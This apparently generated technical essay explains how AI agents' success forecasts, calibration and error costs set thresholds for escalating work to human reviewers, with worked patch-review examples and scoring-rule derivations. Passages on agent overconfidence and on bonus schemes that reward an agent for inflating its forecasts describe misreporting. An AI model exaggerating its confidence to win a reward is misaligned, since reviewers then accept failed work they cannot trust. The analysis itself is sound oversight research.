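# Unequal error costs in AI agents' success forecasts and in decisions to call a human

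## Success forecasts, escalation and the two kinds of error

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, that works through a task over many steps, responding to the result of each. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run. A failed run can still produce output that looks finished, so people who hand work to agents have to decide which results to check. They can use a success forecast, which is a stated probability that a run will succeed or has succeeded. They accept work with a high forecast unread and escalate work with a low one, which means sending it to a human reviewer or, in some systems, to a stronger model. This can lead them to accept bad work or to spend a reviewer's time on good work, and these two errors are rarely equally harmful.

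*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to fix how Open Library, an online book catalogue, handles one identifier in its searches. The agent's patch, or proposed change to the code, added a single line. A second agent running on the same model read the patch, noted that it followed the pattern of similar identifiers, and put the chance of success at 85%. The patch failed. A programmer who sees the plausible line and the 85% estimate must decide, before knowing the outcome, whether to read the surrounding code or merge the patch into the shared version.

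Any such figure depends on what the forecaster has to go on. Kaddour and colleagues write it as

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

where IS stands for "I succeed", M is the underlying model, t is the task and I is the information available when someone asks. Before the run, I holds the task description and the existing code. Halfway through it also holds the partial work, and afterwards the finished patch. Three forecasts for one run can therefore differ without any of them being unreasonable. Some commercial tools use a coarser scale. The coding agent in Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) reports green, yellow or red confidence at several points in a session, and waits for the user's approval when it is unsure of its plan.

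Success also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A correct result may not be enough. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that audits patient records, whose run might count as successful only if it reaches the right verdict without a disqualifying procedural error.

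### Four outcomes and their costs

The programmer either accepts the patch or reviews it, and the patch is either sound or has failed, so there are four possible combinations. Weather services count the same four when they check yes-or-no forecasts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which works under the World Meteorological Organization, calls them hit, miss, false alarm and correct negative. Here the event to catch is a failed run, so reviewing a failed patch is a hit, accepting a failed patch is a miss, reviewing a sound patch is a false alarm, and accepting a sound patch is a correct negative.

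| | The run was sound | The run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unread | Correct negative: cost 0 | Miss (false success prediction): cost 10 |
| Reviewed | False alarm (needless intervention): cost 1 | Hit: cost 1 |

A false success prediction is a forecast or report that leads someone to accept failed work. A needless intervention is a human review of work that was sound. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), the human bears a labour cost whenever the agent escalates, a larger error cost when the agent goes ahead and is wrong, and no cost when it goes ahead and is right. The running example assumes a cost of 1 unit for a review and 10 for an accepted failure. Only the ratio affects the decision, since doubling both costs would not change which patches are worth reading.

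The table is simplified in two ways. Its reviewer finds every fault, which real reviewers do not. It also leaves out the work of redoing a failed task, because someone has to do that whether the fault is found in review or a month later. The 10 stands for the extra damage of finding the fault late.

If one unit is a review that takes half an hour of an engineer's time, an accepted failure at 10 units is equivalent to five hours of that time. Time spent waiting for a review also counts. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe a code repository at the web company Vercel where every pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) once needed a human reviewer, and the average change took 29 hours to go from ready to merged. Reviewers' time also becomes scarcer as the number of agents grows. GitHub's *Agent pull requests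 are everywhere. Here's how to review them* points out that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, while the number of people able to read the results stays the same.

Reverts, which undo a change in the code, and rollbacks, which return a live site to an earlier version, are signs that a bad change was accepted. Vercel tracked both when it began letting an automated classifier approve low-risk changes without human review, and it decided in advance to stop the trial if either rate rose above three times its usual level. The classifier deliberately leans towards calling changes risky, because a wrong "high" leads to one unnecessary review, while a wrong "low" puts unread risky code into production. It judges how dangerous a change could be, but a sensible rule for calling a human also needs an estimate of how likely the change is to work. A failure in a documentation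 page may matter less than the time a review would have taken, whereas a failure in a payment system can do enough harm to justify far more than ten reviews.

A bad change can do far more than 10 units of damage. *Governing AI Agents*, from the Wharton business school, describes a week in March 2026 when Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages, one of which blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Internal documents linked a run of incidents to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon disputed the link, saying that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that its root cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code. Whichever account is right, an outage of that kind shows how much damage a bad change can do.

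When a missed event does much more harm than a false alarm, it can be rational to accept many false alarms. The weather group's example is fog at airports, where a missed event is so expensive that forecasters may be right to predict fog more often than it occurs.

### Calibration and discrimination

How well forecasts can guide this decision depends on their calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. Ten invented runs illustrate both properties, and run 6 is the patch that failed after a forecast of 85%.

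| Run | Forecast | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | sound (1) | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | sound (1) | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | sound (1) | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.85 | sound (1) | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.85 | sound (1) | 0.0225 |
| 6 | 0.85 | failed (0) | 0.7225 |
| 7 | 0.85 | failed (0) | 0.7225 |
| 8 | 0.60 | sound (1) | 0.1600 |
| 9 | 0.60 | failed (0) | 0.3600 |
| 10 | 0.60 | failed (0) | 0.3600 |

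Six of the ten runs succeeded, a base rate of 0.6. The agent's average forecast is 0.805, so it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. The last column adds up to 2.3775, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.238. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), with a table of ten rain forecasts. He counted the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, so his figures are twice the modern ones. He wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by writing down something other than what he believed. A score with this property is now called a proper scoring rule.

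Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in b − average forecast in b|

With one bin for each stated value, the three runs at 0.95 all succeeded (a gap of 0.05), the four at 0.85 succeeded half the time (0.35), and the three at 0.60 succeeded once (0.267). The ECE is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.015 + 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.235. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* points out that the choice of bins is typically arbitrary. Putting 0.85 and 0.95 into a single bin lowers the ECE of the same ten forecasts to 0.205, because the agent's slight underconfidence at 0.95 cancels part of its overconfidence at 0.85. Smoothed versions of the ECE need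 no bins, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses one. Ten runs are too few to estimate an agent's calibration with any formula.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success has a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is how often that bet wins. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 16 pairs, the failure has it in 2, and the two tie in 6. With each tie counted as half a win, AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

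A forecaster can have either property without the other. One that gives every patch 0.6, regardless of its content, is perfectly calibrated on these ten runs, with an ECE of 0. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding which patches to read, since any cut-off sends all ten to the reviewer or none. A forecaster that gives 0.99 to each of the six sound patches and 0.95 to each of the four failures ranks every sound patch above every failure, but is wildly overconfident about the failures.

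In the running example, reviewing a patch costs 1 unit and accepting a failed one costs 10. Reviewing all ten patches costs 10 units, and reviewing none costs 40. Someone who takes the forecasts at face value should review every patch whose forecast chance of success is below 0.9. That threshold depends only on the two unit costs.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Cost when reading everything below 0.9 | Lowest cost with any single cut-off |
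|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the table | 0.235 | 0.79 | 0.238 | 7 | 7 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 10 | 10 |
| Perfect ranking, overconfident | 0.386 | 1 | 0.361 | 40 | 4 |

The perfect ranker has the worst Brier score of the three and causes the greatest loss when its forecasts are taken at face value, because they are all above 0.9 and all four failures go unreviewed. Yet if a reviewer had learned how its forecasts relate to outcomes and checked everything below 0.97, the loss would be only 4 units, the minimum possible while catching every failure. No such adjustment helps with the constant forecast, which doesn't distinguish successes from failures. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) treats AUROC as a measure of potential performance in this sense. A correction that changes the forecasts but keeps their order leaves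 AUROC unchanged, though it can raise or lower the Brier score.

The first two rows are odder. Their Brier scores are nearly identical, though one forecaster saves three reviews in ten and the other saves none. The reason is that the Brier score mixes the two properties. With forecasts grouped by stated value, it splits into

Brier score = base-rate term + calibration penalty − discrimination credit

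The base-rate term is the base rate times its complement, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the constant forecast's score. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between forecast and success rate within the groups, and the discrimination credit is the average squared distance of the groups' success rates from 0.6. The agent in the table scores 0.240 + 0.071 − 0.073 = 0.238, because the penalty for its overconfidence cancels nearly all the credit it gets for telling patches apart. Brier had already warned that good agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies does not determine how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones tend to lie near the extremes.

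In a working system, each finished run comes with a forecast, and runs whose forecasts fall below a threshold go to a reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the whole as c·a + (1 − c)·h, where c is the share of runs accepted unread, a is the success rate among those, and h is the chance that review ends in a sound result. With the ten runs and a threshold of 0.9, c is 0.3 and a is 1. A reviewer who puts things right nine times in ten then brings the total to 0.93, and a careless one lowers it however good the forecasts are. The threshold also fixes the reviewer's workload, which here is seven patches in ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) holds that a percentage without an expected number of human cases is not an operating policy, and that each escalation needs a named person or role who owns the decision. Once enough results are in, someone can compare them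 with the forecasts and learn, say, that runs this agent rated at 85% succeeded only 50% of the time, then adjust its later forecasts to match. These results arrive unevenly, because review gives a verdict on a patch at once, while a failure in an accepted patch may take weeks to appear.

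## How unequal costs set the point of escalation

The threshold of 0.9 for the ten patches comes from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a run succeeded, c the cost of a review and L the cost of an accepted failure. Accepting the work costs L with probability 1 − p, or (1 − p)L on average, and a review costs c, provided the reviewer catches every fault. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when c is less than (1 − p)L, or, rearranged, when

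p < 1 − c/L

If a review costs c = 1 and accepting a faulty patch costs L = 10, the threshold 1 − c/L is 0.9. The forecast for the Open Library patch is 85%, which is below the threshold. Accepting the patch unread would cost 1.5 units on average, while reviewing it costs 1. At a forecast of 95%, accepting would cost 0.5 on average, half a unit less than a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the forecasts equal the true probabilities. Their proof doesn't show whether language models act on such a threshold when told the costs.

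| Cost of an accepted failure, in reviews | Review when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (never review) |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The threshold for skipping review moves closer to 1 as failures become more costly relative to reviews. When a failure costs 100 times as much as a review, the decision can depend on whether a run has a 98% or a 99.5% chance of success, and checking forecasts that precisely takes hundreds of finished runs. Without those results, it may be better to review every run.

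### Costs, regrets and a fixed baseline

Much of the literature writes the threshold as a ratio of two error costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give it as

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of acting when it was right to hold back, and c_FN is the cost of holding back when it was right to act. If "acting" means accepting a patch, the obvious numbers to put in are 10 and 1. They give 10/11, or 0.909, which doesn't match the 0.9 above.

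The mismatch comes from using the full cost of 10 in the ratio formula. When a patch has failed, even the right decision costs 1 unit, because someone has to review the patch, so the wrong decision adds only 9. The ratio formula requires these differences, which decision theorists call regrets. An action's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best action in the same circumstances.

| | The run was sound | The run failed |
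|---|---|---|
| Accepted unread | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Reviewed | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Now the ratio is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The two formulas always agree because (L − c)/((L − c) + c) simplifies to 1 − c/L. Yamin and colleagues make the same conversion for problems stated as rewards, by subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff available in that state. Using raw costs in the ratio makes little difference when an accepted failure costs ten times as much as a review. But if it cost only twice as much, the threshold would be 0.67 instead of 0.5, and many runs would go to a reviewer even though accepting them would cost less.

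Regrets can guide the choice of action, but adding them up doesn't give the total gain or loss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows this with a well-known data set on German loan applicants. Its cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. In cash terms, though, the bank loses 5 on a default, gains 1 on a repaid loan, and neither gains nor loses on a refusal. With one customer of each of the four kinds, the bank ends up 4 worse off. With four borrowers who all repay, it ends up 4 better off. The true difference is 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0. Elkan calls the table erroneous. It is wrong as accounting, but its entries are exactly the regrets, so it still leads to the right lending decisions. An operator can likewise use regrets to compare two thresholds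 on the same batch of runs, but not to compare this month's batch with last month's.

### From character recognition to credit cards

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow of IBM worked on machines that read printed characters, and in 1957 he derived the best rule for when such a machine should decline to name a character and pass it on for a rescan or manual inspection. His 1970 paper "On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff", reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), restates the rule with costs. The machine should reject a character when the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where

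t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

and W_e, W_r and W_c are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. Costs of 10, 1 and 0 give t = 0.1, and so the same threshold of 0.9.

Chow also worked out the threshold's effects over many decisions. Every accepted item has at least a 90% chance of being right, so on average at most one accepted item in ten is wrong. Raising the threshold slightly sends about ten more items to inspection for each error it prevents, so the change breaks even when ten reviews cost as much as one accepted failure. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers.

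That result holds only if the probabilities are right. Of the ten patches, a programmer using a cut-off of 0.8 would accept the seven rated 0.85 or 0.95. The forecasts imply an average of 0.75 failures among those seven, but two failed. Chow recommended this kind of comparison, between predicted and observed errors, as a quick check on a model's assumptions.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call Chow's rule inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data. They prefer methods that find the threshold from the two costs and the observed rates of correct and mistaken acceptance. For example, the invented forecaster ranked perfectly but was wildly overconfident, and a cut-off of 0.97 worked far better for it than the theoretical 0.9. Forecasts need not be accurate everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive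 Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. With a threshold of 0.8, a forecast of 0.96 leads to the same decision as the true probability of 0.88 would.

Elkan treated the more general problem of decisions whose errors have different costs, and let those costs vary from case to case. In his example, a bank earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate card payment and loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if the chance that it is legitimate is above about 0.85, but a $1,000 payment only if that chance is above about 0.96. The costs of agents' errors also vary from task to task, so a single escalation threshold for work on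 documentation pages and payment systems will be wrong for at least one of them.

Elkan recommended leaving the training data alone, estimating the probabilities as well as possible and applying the costs afterwards. He derived the correct way to build costs into training data, which is to change the proportion of examples from each class, but argued that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Keeping costs out of an agent's forecast also lets people reuse it when the cost of a review changes. If the forecaster has been trained or told to be cautious, and its forecast of 85% already includes a margin for the cost of failure, applying a 90% threshold counts that cost twice.

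### A reviewer who misses faults

Suppose a review catches a failure only with probability d. It still costs c, and it now leaves a failure undetected with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The benefit of the review shrinks from (1 − p)L to (1 − p)dL, so it is worth having when

p < 1 − c/(dL)

For a reviewer who catches half of all failures, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The patch with an 85% forecast should then be merged without review, at an expected cost of 1.5 units, because a review would cost 1 unit and the failures it missed would add an expected 0.75. At d = 0.1 the threshold reaches zero, because a review saves at most 1 unit per run on average and costs 1 unit.

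The formula sends less work to a reviewer who misses more failures, but it compares only the choices on offer, and a better reviewer may be worth paying for. For the 85% patch, raising d from 0.5 to 1 cuts the cost of the best choice from 1.5 to 1. The value of d is also unlikely to stay fixed, since reviewers' accuracy can fall as their workload rises.

The lower threshold also relies more on the forecasts. Applied to the ten patches with d = 0.5, it sends three to review, and the expected cost is 33 units: 3 for the reviews, 10 for the one of two failures that the reviewer is expected to miss, and 20 for the two failures rated 0.85 that nobody reviews. Keeping the old threshold of 0.9 would cost only 27. The formula is sound, but the runs rated 0.85 succeeded only half the time, and at that success rate even a reviewer who catches half the failures saves more than the review costs.

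### What a constant bias costs

Suppose an agent's forecasts are too high by a constant m, so it reports p + m when the true probability of success is p. A user who reviews every task with a forecast below 0.9 will then review only those with a true probability below 0.9 − m. If m is 0.1, the effective threshold is 0.8.

The runs that suffer are those whose true probability lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The user accepts them and should have reviewed them. Each costs 10(1 − p) on average instead of 1, an excess of 10(0.9 − p), which runs from nothing at 0.9 up to a full unit at 0.8. If the true probabilities of an agent's runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average excess over all runs is the area of a triangle with base m and height 10m:

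½ × m × 10m = 5m²

A bias of 0.1 therefore adds 0.05 units of cost per run, about 5% of the best policy's 0.95 units on the same spread of runs. A bias of 0.2, close to the average overconfidence in the ten invented runs, adds four times as much.

Assuming an even spread can make the bias look less harmful than it is. If every run had a true probability of success just above 0.8, the agent would rate each one just above 0.9, and its user would accept them all at a cost of nearly 2 units each, when a review would have cost 1. The same bias can therefore add almost nothing to the cost of one kind of task and nearly double the cost of another.

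Underconfidence of 0.1 also costs 0.05 units per run on the even spread, because the effective threshold becomes 1 and every run goes to review. Greater underconfidence adds no further cost. The cost of overconfidence keeps rising past 0.1 and reaches 0.45 units per run at 0.3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in general that a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost, with overconfident agents going ahead too often and underconfident ones escalating too often. A user who knows the bias can cancel it by moving the threshold by the same amount, for instance to 0.95 for an agent whose forecasts are always 5 percentage points too high. Few agents have a constant bias, and the agent in the ten-run table did not have one.

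### Waiting for more evidence

A programmer with a doubtful patch can often buy more evidence before deciding. Suppose a test costs 0.1 units, and that about 93% of sound patches pass it, as do 28% of failed ones. For a patch with an 85% chance of being sound, the test has a 5/6 chance of passing, which raises the probability to 0.95, and a 1/6 chance of failing, which lowers it to 0.35. After a pass, the programmer accepts the patch at an expected cost of 0.5. After a fail, it goes to review at a cost of 1. The expected cost of testing first is

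0.1 + (5/6 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 1) ≈ 0.68

Reviewing immediately costs 1 and accepting immediately costs 1.5, so running the test is clearly the best choice. It would be worth running at any cost up to about 0.42.

The test is worth running because its result can change the decision, even though the average probability after the test is still 0.85 (5/6 × 0.95 + 1/6 × 0.35). A test that could only move the probability to 0.82 or 0.88 would be useless here, because the patch would need a review either way.

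For this test, the same arithmetic gives two thresholds. If the forecast chance of success is below about 0.76, the programmer should go straight to review. Above about 0.97, the patch can be merged without review, and between the two it is best to run the test. The single threshold of 0.9 is right only when no further evidence is worth gathering.

An agent can also gather evidence by asking the user, but answering takes effort. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. In tests on the game of 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort. They object to fixed confidence thresholds because these need separate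 tuning for each task.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that cannot continue without a missing piece of information, which it can search for or request from a human who may not be free to answer. The best policy is to search until a set number of searches have failed and then ask. The agent may keep searching while it waits, and in one worked case it does so until five searches have failed, regardless of the cost of submitting the question.

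### Escalation as an optimal stopping problem

At every step of a long run, an agent can continue or call a human. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, in which one can stop and accept a known loss or accept a small loss to see what comes next. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models a small "junior" language model that can hand a task to a stronger, more expensive "senior" model partway through writing its answer.

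The junior model writes its answer in T steps, and each step yields a signal. One such signal is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. A running estimate b of the chance that the finished answer will be right is kept in log-odds form, as log(b/(1 − b)), because evidence then simply adds up:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [ P(signal | success) / P(signal | failure) ]

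The patch test works the same way. A probability of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73. A pass is 3.35 times as likely for a sound patch as for a failed one, so it adds 1.21 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 0.95. A fail subtracts 2.35 and lowers the probability to 0.35. Shaikh learns these ratios from past answers with known results instead of treating low entropy as a sign of success, since a model can be confidently wrong.

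Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and the senior model is right with probability q. Handing over now costs γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing the remaining T − t steps and giving the junior model's answer costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. It is cheaper to hand over when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

If the senior model never errs and no steps remain, the threshold is again 1 − c/L. The last term raises the threshold early in the answer, when the junior model still has most of its work to do.

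Shaikh calls this threshold myopic, because it ignores what the next steps might reveal. The full solution works backwards from the end. Let V_t(b) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards:

V_T(b) = min { γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − b)L }

V_t(b) = min { γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(next b)] }

At the last step, the agent can only hand over or answer. At every earlier step, it compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the average of the lowest costs that could follow. The patch test calculation was a one-step version of this comparison. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold at each step, because a higher estimate now makes higher estimates later more likely, so continuing never becomes a worse choice as b rises. The thresholds can rise or fall over the course of an answer, since the cost of the remaining steps favours handing over early while the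 value of further evidence favours waiting.

In a simulation of 40,000 queries of 40 steps each, the junior model was right 60% of the time and the senior model 90%. A wrong answer cost 1, a handover 0.15 and a step 0.002. The last column of the table below is the cost of wrong answers plus the cost of computing.

| Policy | Accuracy | Share handed over | Computing cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
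| Junior model only | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Senior model only | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Myopic threshold | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The myopic threshold starts at 0.828, above the initial estimate of 0.60, and 62% of queries go to the senior model at the first step. Under optimal stopping, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for nearly the whole answer and jumps to 0.75 at the end. Even when failure looks likely, checking again adds a penalty of only 0.002. As Shaikh says, the accuracies above the senior model's own 90% are an artefact of assuming that the senior model does equally well on easy and hard queries.

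### When the estimate is wrong

These policies assume a correct estimate b, and a real system has only an approximation. Shaikh proves a limit on the damage. If the system decides at the myopic threshold, the expected extra cost of using the approximation is at most

L × average |true b − estimated b|

In the running example, an average error of 0.1 can cost at most 1 unit per run. The constant bias cost nearly that much when all the true probabilities were just above 0.8, and 0.05 units when they were evenly spread.

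The limit doesn't hold at other thresholds, where a small error in the estimate can cause a much larger loss. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the true value is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51. The system answers because the estimate is above the threshold. With the simulation's costs, answering costs 0.51 and handing over would have cost 0.25, so the system loses 0.26 through an error of 0.02.

The bound compares two systems that use the same decision rule, so it can't establish Shaikh's conclusion that better calibration is worth more than a better rule. In the simulation, the myopic and optimal policies had identical and exact estimates, so the difference between their total costs, 0.195 and 0.151, came from the rule alone. Bad estimates also did serious damage. When 30% of the failing queries showed the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of handovers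 fell from 47% to 37% even though more were needed.

Even the constant forecast of 0.6 for the ten patches was calibrated, so ordinary calibration does not by itself keep the extra cost low. The bound on that cost depends on how far the forecast is from the best estimate the evidence allows. Shaikh therefore recommends judging estimates by their Brier score, which penalises failing to use the available evidence, and treating the expected calibration error only as a warning sign.

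The updating rule also assumes that the signals are independent of each other once one knows whether the answer will succeed. Shaikh says plainly that this is false for real text, so the rule can count the same evidence twice. If a patch with an even chance of being sound passes the test described above, its probability of being sound rises to 0.77, and it should go to review. Treating a second pass of the identical test as fresh evidence would raise the figure to 0.92, and the programmer would accept the patch at a true expected cost of 2.3 units. In a simulation with moderately correlated signals, the harm was slight, and the method still had a lower total cost than a simple entropy cut-off (0.158 against 0.166).

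### A test on two coding models

Shaikh also ran a version of the method on real models, using Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters as the junior and with 7 billion as the senior. Both are much smaller than the models behind current agents. The tasks were 257 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, and unit tests checked each answer. The junior solved 62.3% of the problems and the senior 80.9%. A logistic regression estimated the chance of success from running averages of entropy and two related signals.

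The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer, no better than chance, to 0.76 at the end. Between about a quarter and just over halfway through, the current signals hardly separated good answers from bad ones and at times pointed the wrong way. In the idealised model, by contrast, enough independent signals always reveal the truth.

The system handed a task over as soon as the estimate fell below a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and reached 74.7% accuracy. It generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the junior model working alone, because it abandoned many answers early. Letting the junior model finish every answer and then handing over the least confident ones took 1.41 times as many tokens as the junior model alone to reach 75%. These totals count tokens from both models equally,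 although the senior model has almost five times as many parameters, so the true saving is uncertain.

The test supports stopping an answer early when it is likely to fail. It provides little evidence about the rest of the theory, because it used a constant threshold and did not use the backward calculation. An AUROC of 0.76 also does not show that the estimates were calibrated, and the bound on extra cost depends on calibration.

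Its counts do show how far the senior model's reliability depended on the task. It solved 54 of the 97 problems that the junior model failed, and 154 of the 160 that the junior model solved. Let q₀ be the chance that escalated work ends up right when the agent's own work would have failed, and q₁ the same chance when the agent's work would have been sound. Escalation is then worth its cost c when

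p < (q₀ − c/L) / (q₀ + 1 − q₁)

A human reviewer who never spoils correct work has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = d, which gives the earlier formula for a reviewer who misses faults. Shaikh's model sets both q₁ and q₀ equal to q. The threshold is 0.77 with the counts from the coding test and a handover that costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer. Using the senior model's overall success rate of 81% for both q₁ and q₀ would lower the threshold to 0.71. The junior model would then keep tasks with forecasts between 0.71 and 0.77, even though handing them over would cost less.

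## Scoring rules that reflect unequal costs

A threshold of 0.9 works as intended only if a forecast of 0.85 matches the forecaster's actual estimate of the chance of success. If a scoring rule gives exaggerated forecasts better scores, training on it will teach an agent to exaggerate.

A scoring rule is a function S(x, y) that assigns a penalty to each forecast x and outcome y, where y is 1 for a sound run and 0 for a failed one. It is proper if a forecaster that believes the chance of success is p can never expect a lower penalty by reporting something else:

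p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0) ≤ p·S(x, 1) + (1 − p)·S(x, 0) for every x

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a higher expected penalty than the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to at least 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line. A forecaster that believes p and reports x expects a penalty of

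p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when x = p. For a belief of p = 0.85, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.1275, and reporting 0.95 or 0.75 adds 0.01 to that penalty.

Other reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is p + x(1 − 2p), which falls as x rises whenever p is above one half. A forecaster with a belief of 0.85 therefore minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 1. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) note in *Properization* that this score is used in machine learning, where it is called mean absolute error.

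A proper score can also stop being proper because of how people use it. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the Brier score, because a bonus for beating some cut-off generally rewards dishonesty. Suppose an agent earns a bonus on each run where its squared error is below 0.04. If it believes its chance of success is 0.7 and reports 0.7, it never gets the bonus, since its squared error is 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure. If it reports 0.85 instead, it gets the bonus whenever it succeeds, which it expects to do 70% of the time.

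### Multiplying the error on failures

In the running example, the regret is 9 units for accepting a failed run and 1 for reviewing a sound one. It is tempting to put this ratio straight into the score by multiplying the squared error on failed runs by k = 9. The expected penalty becomes

p(1 − x)² + k(1 − p)x²

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best report:

x = p / (p + k(1 − p))

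| True chance of success | Best report when k = 9 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

The multiplier divides the reported odds of success by nine. An agent that fully learns this adjustment will report 0.68 for a run with a 95% chance of success, and its forecasts will look badly underconfident to anyone who compares them with outcomes.

The damage is worse if the user then applies the 0.9 threshold. Reported odds of 9 to 1 correspond to true odds of 81 to 1, so the user accepts only runs with a true chance of success of at least about 0.988. That would be the right threshold if an accepted failure cost as much as 82 reviews. Because the user has counted the same costs twice, they review runs with a true chance of 0.95 that would be better to accept.

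Brehmer and Gneiting show that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Gerds and colleagues proposed a score weighted this way in 2008. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, warn medical researchers against it because its weights don't correspond to the costs of any decision, which makes them hard to choose or interpret.

There are two ways to make such a score usable. The user can lower the cut-off to 0.5, which is what the agent reports when the true probability is 0.9. The decisions will then be right, but the reports are still not probabilities, and a reader who doesn't know about the multiplier will misread them. Alternatively, the scorer can convert the agent's report p to p/(p + 9(1 − p)) and apply the penalty to the converted figure. Since the conversion already produces the best possible report, the agent cannot improve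 its expected score by reporting anything other than its true probability. Brehmer and Gneiting call this "properization" and show that it works for most improper scores.

### Building a proper rule from single thresholds

A sounder construction starts from the decision itself. For a threshold t, the user accepts a run when the forecast is above t and reviews it otherwise. The cost-weighted loss charges for wrong decisions only:

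| | The run was sound | The run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast above t, so accepted | 0 | t |
| Forecast at or below t, so reviewed | 1 − t | 0 |

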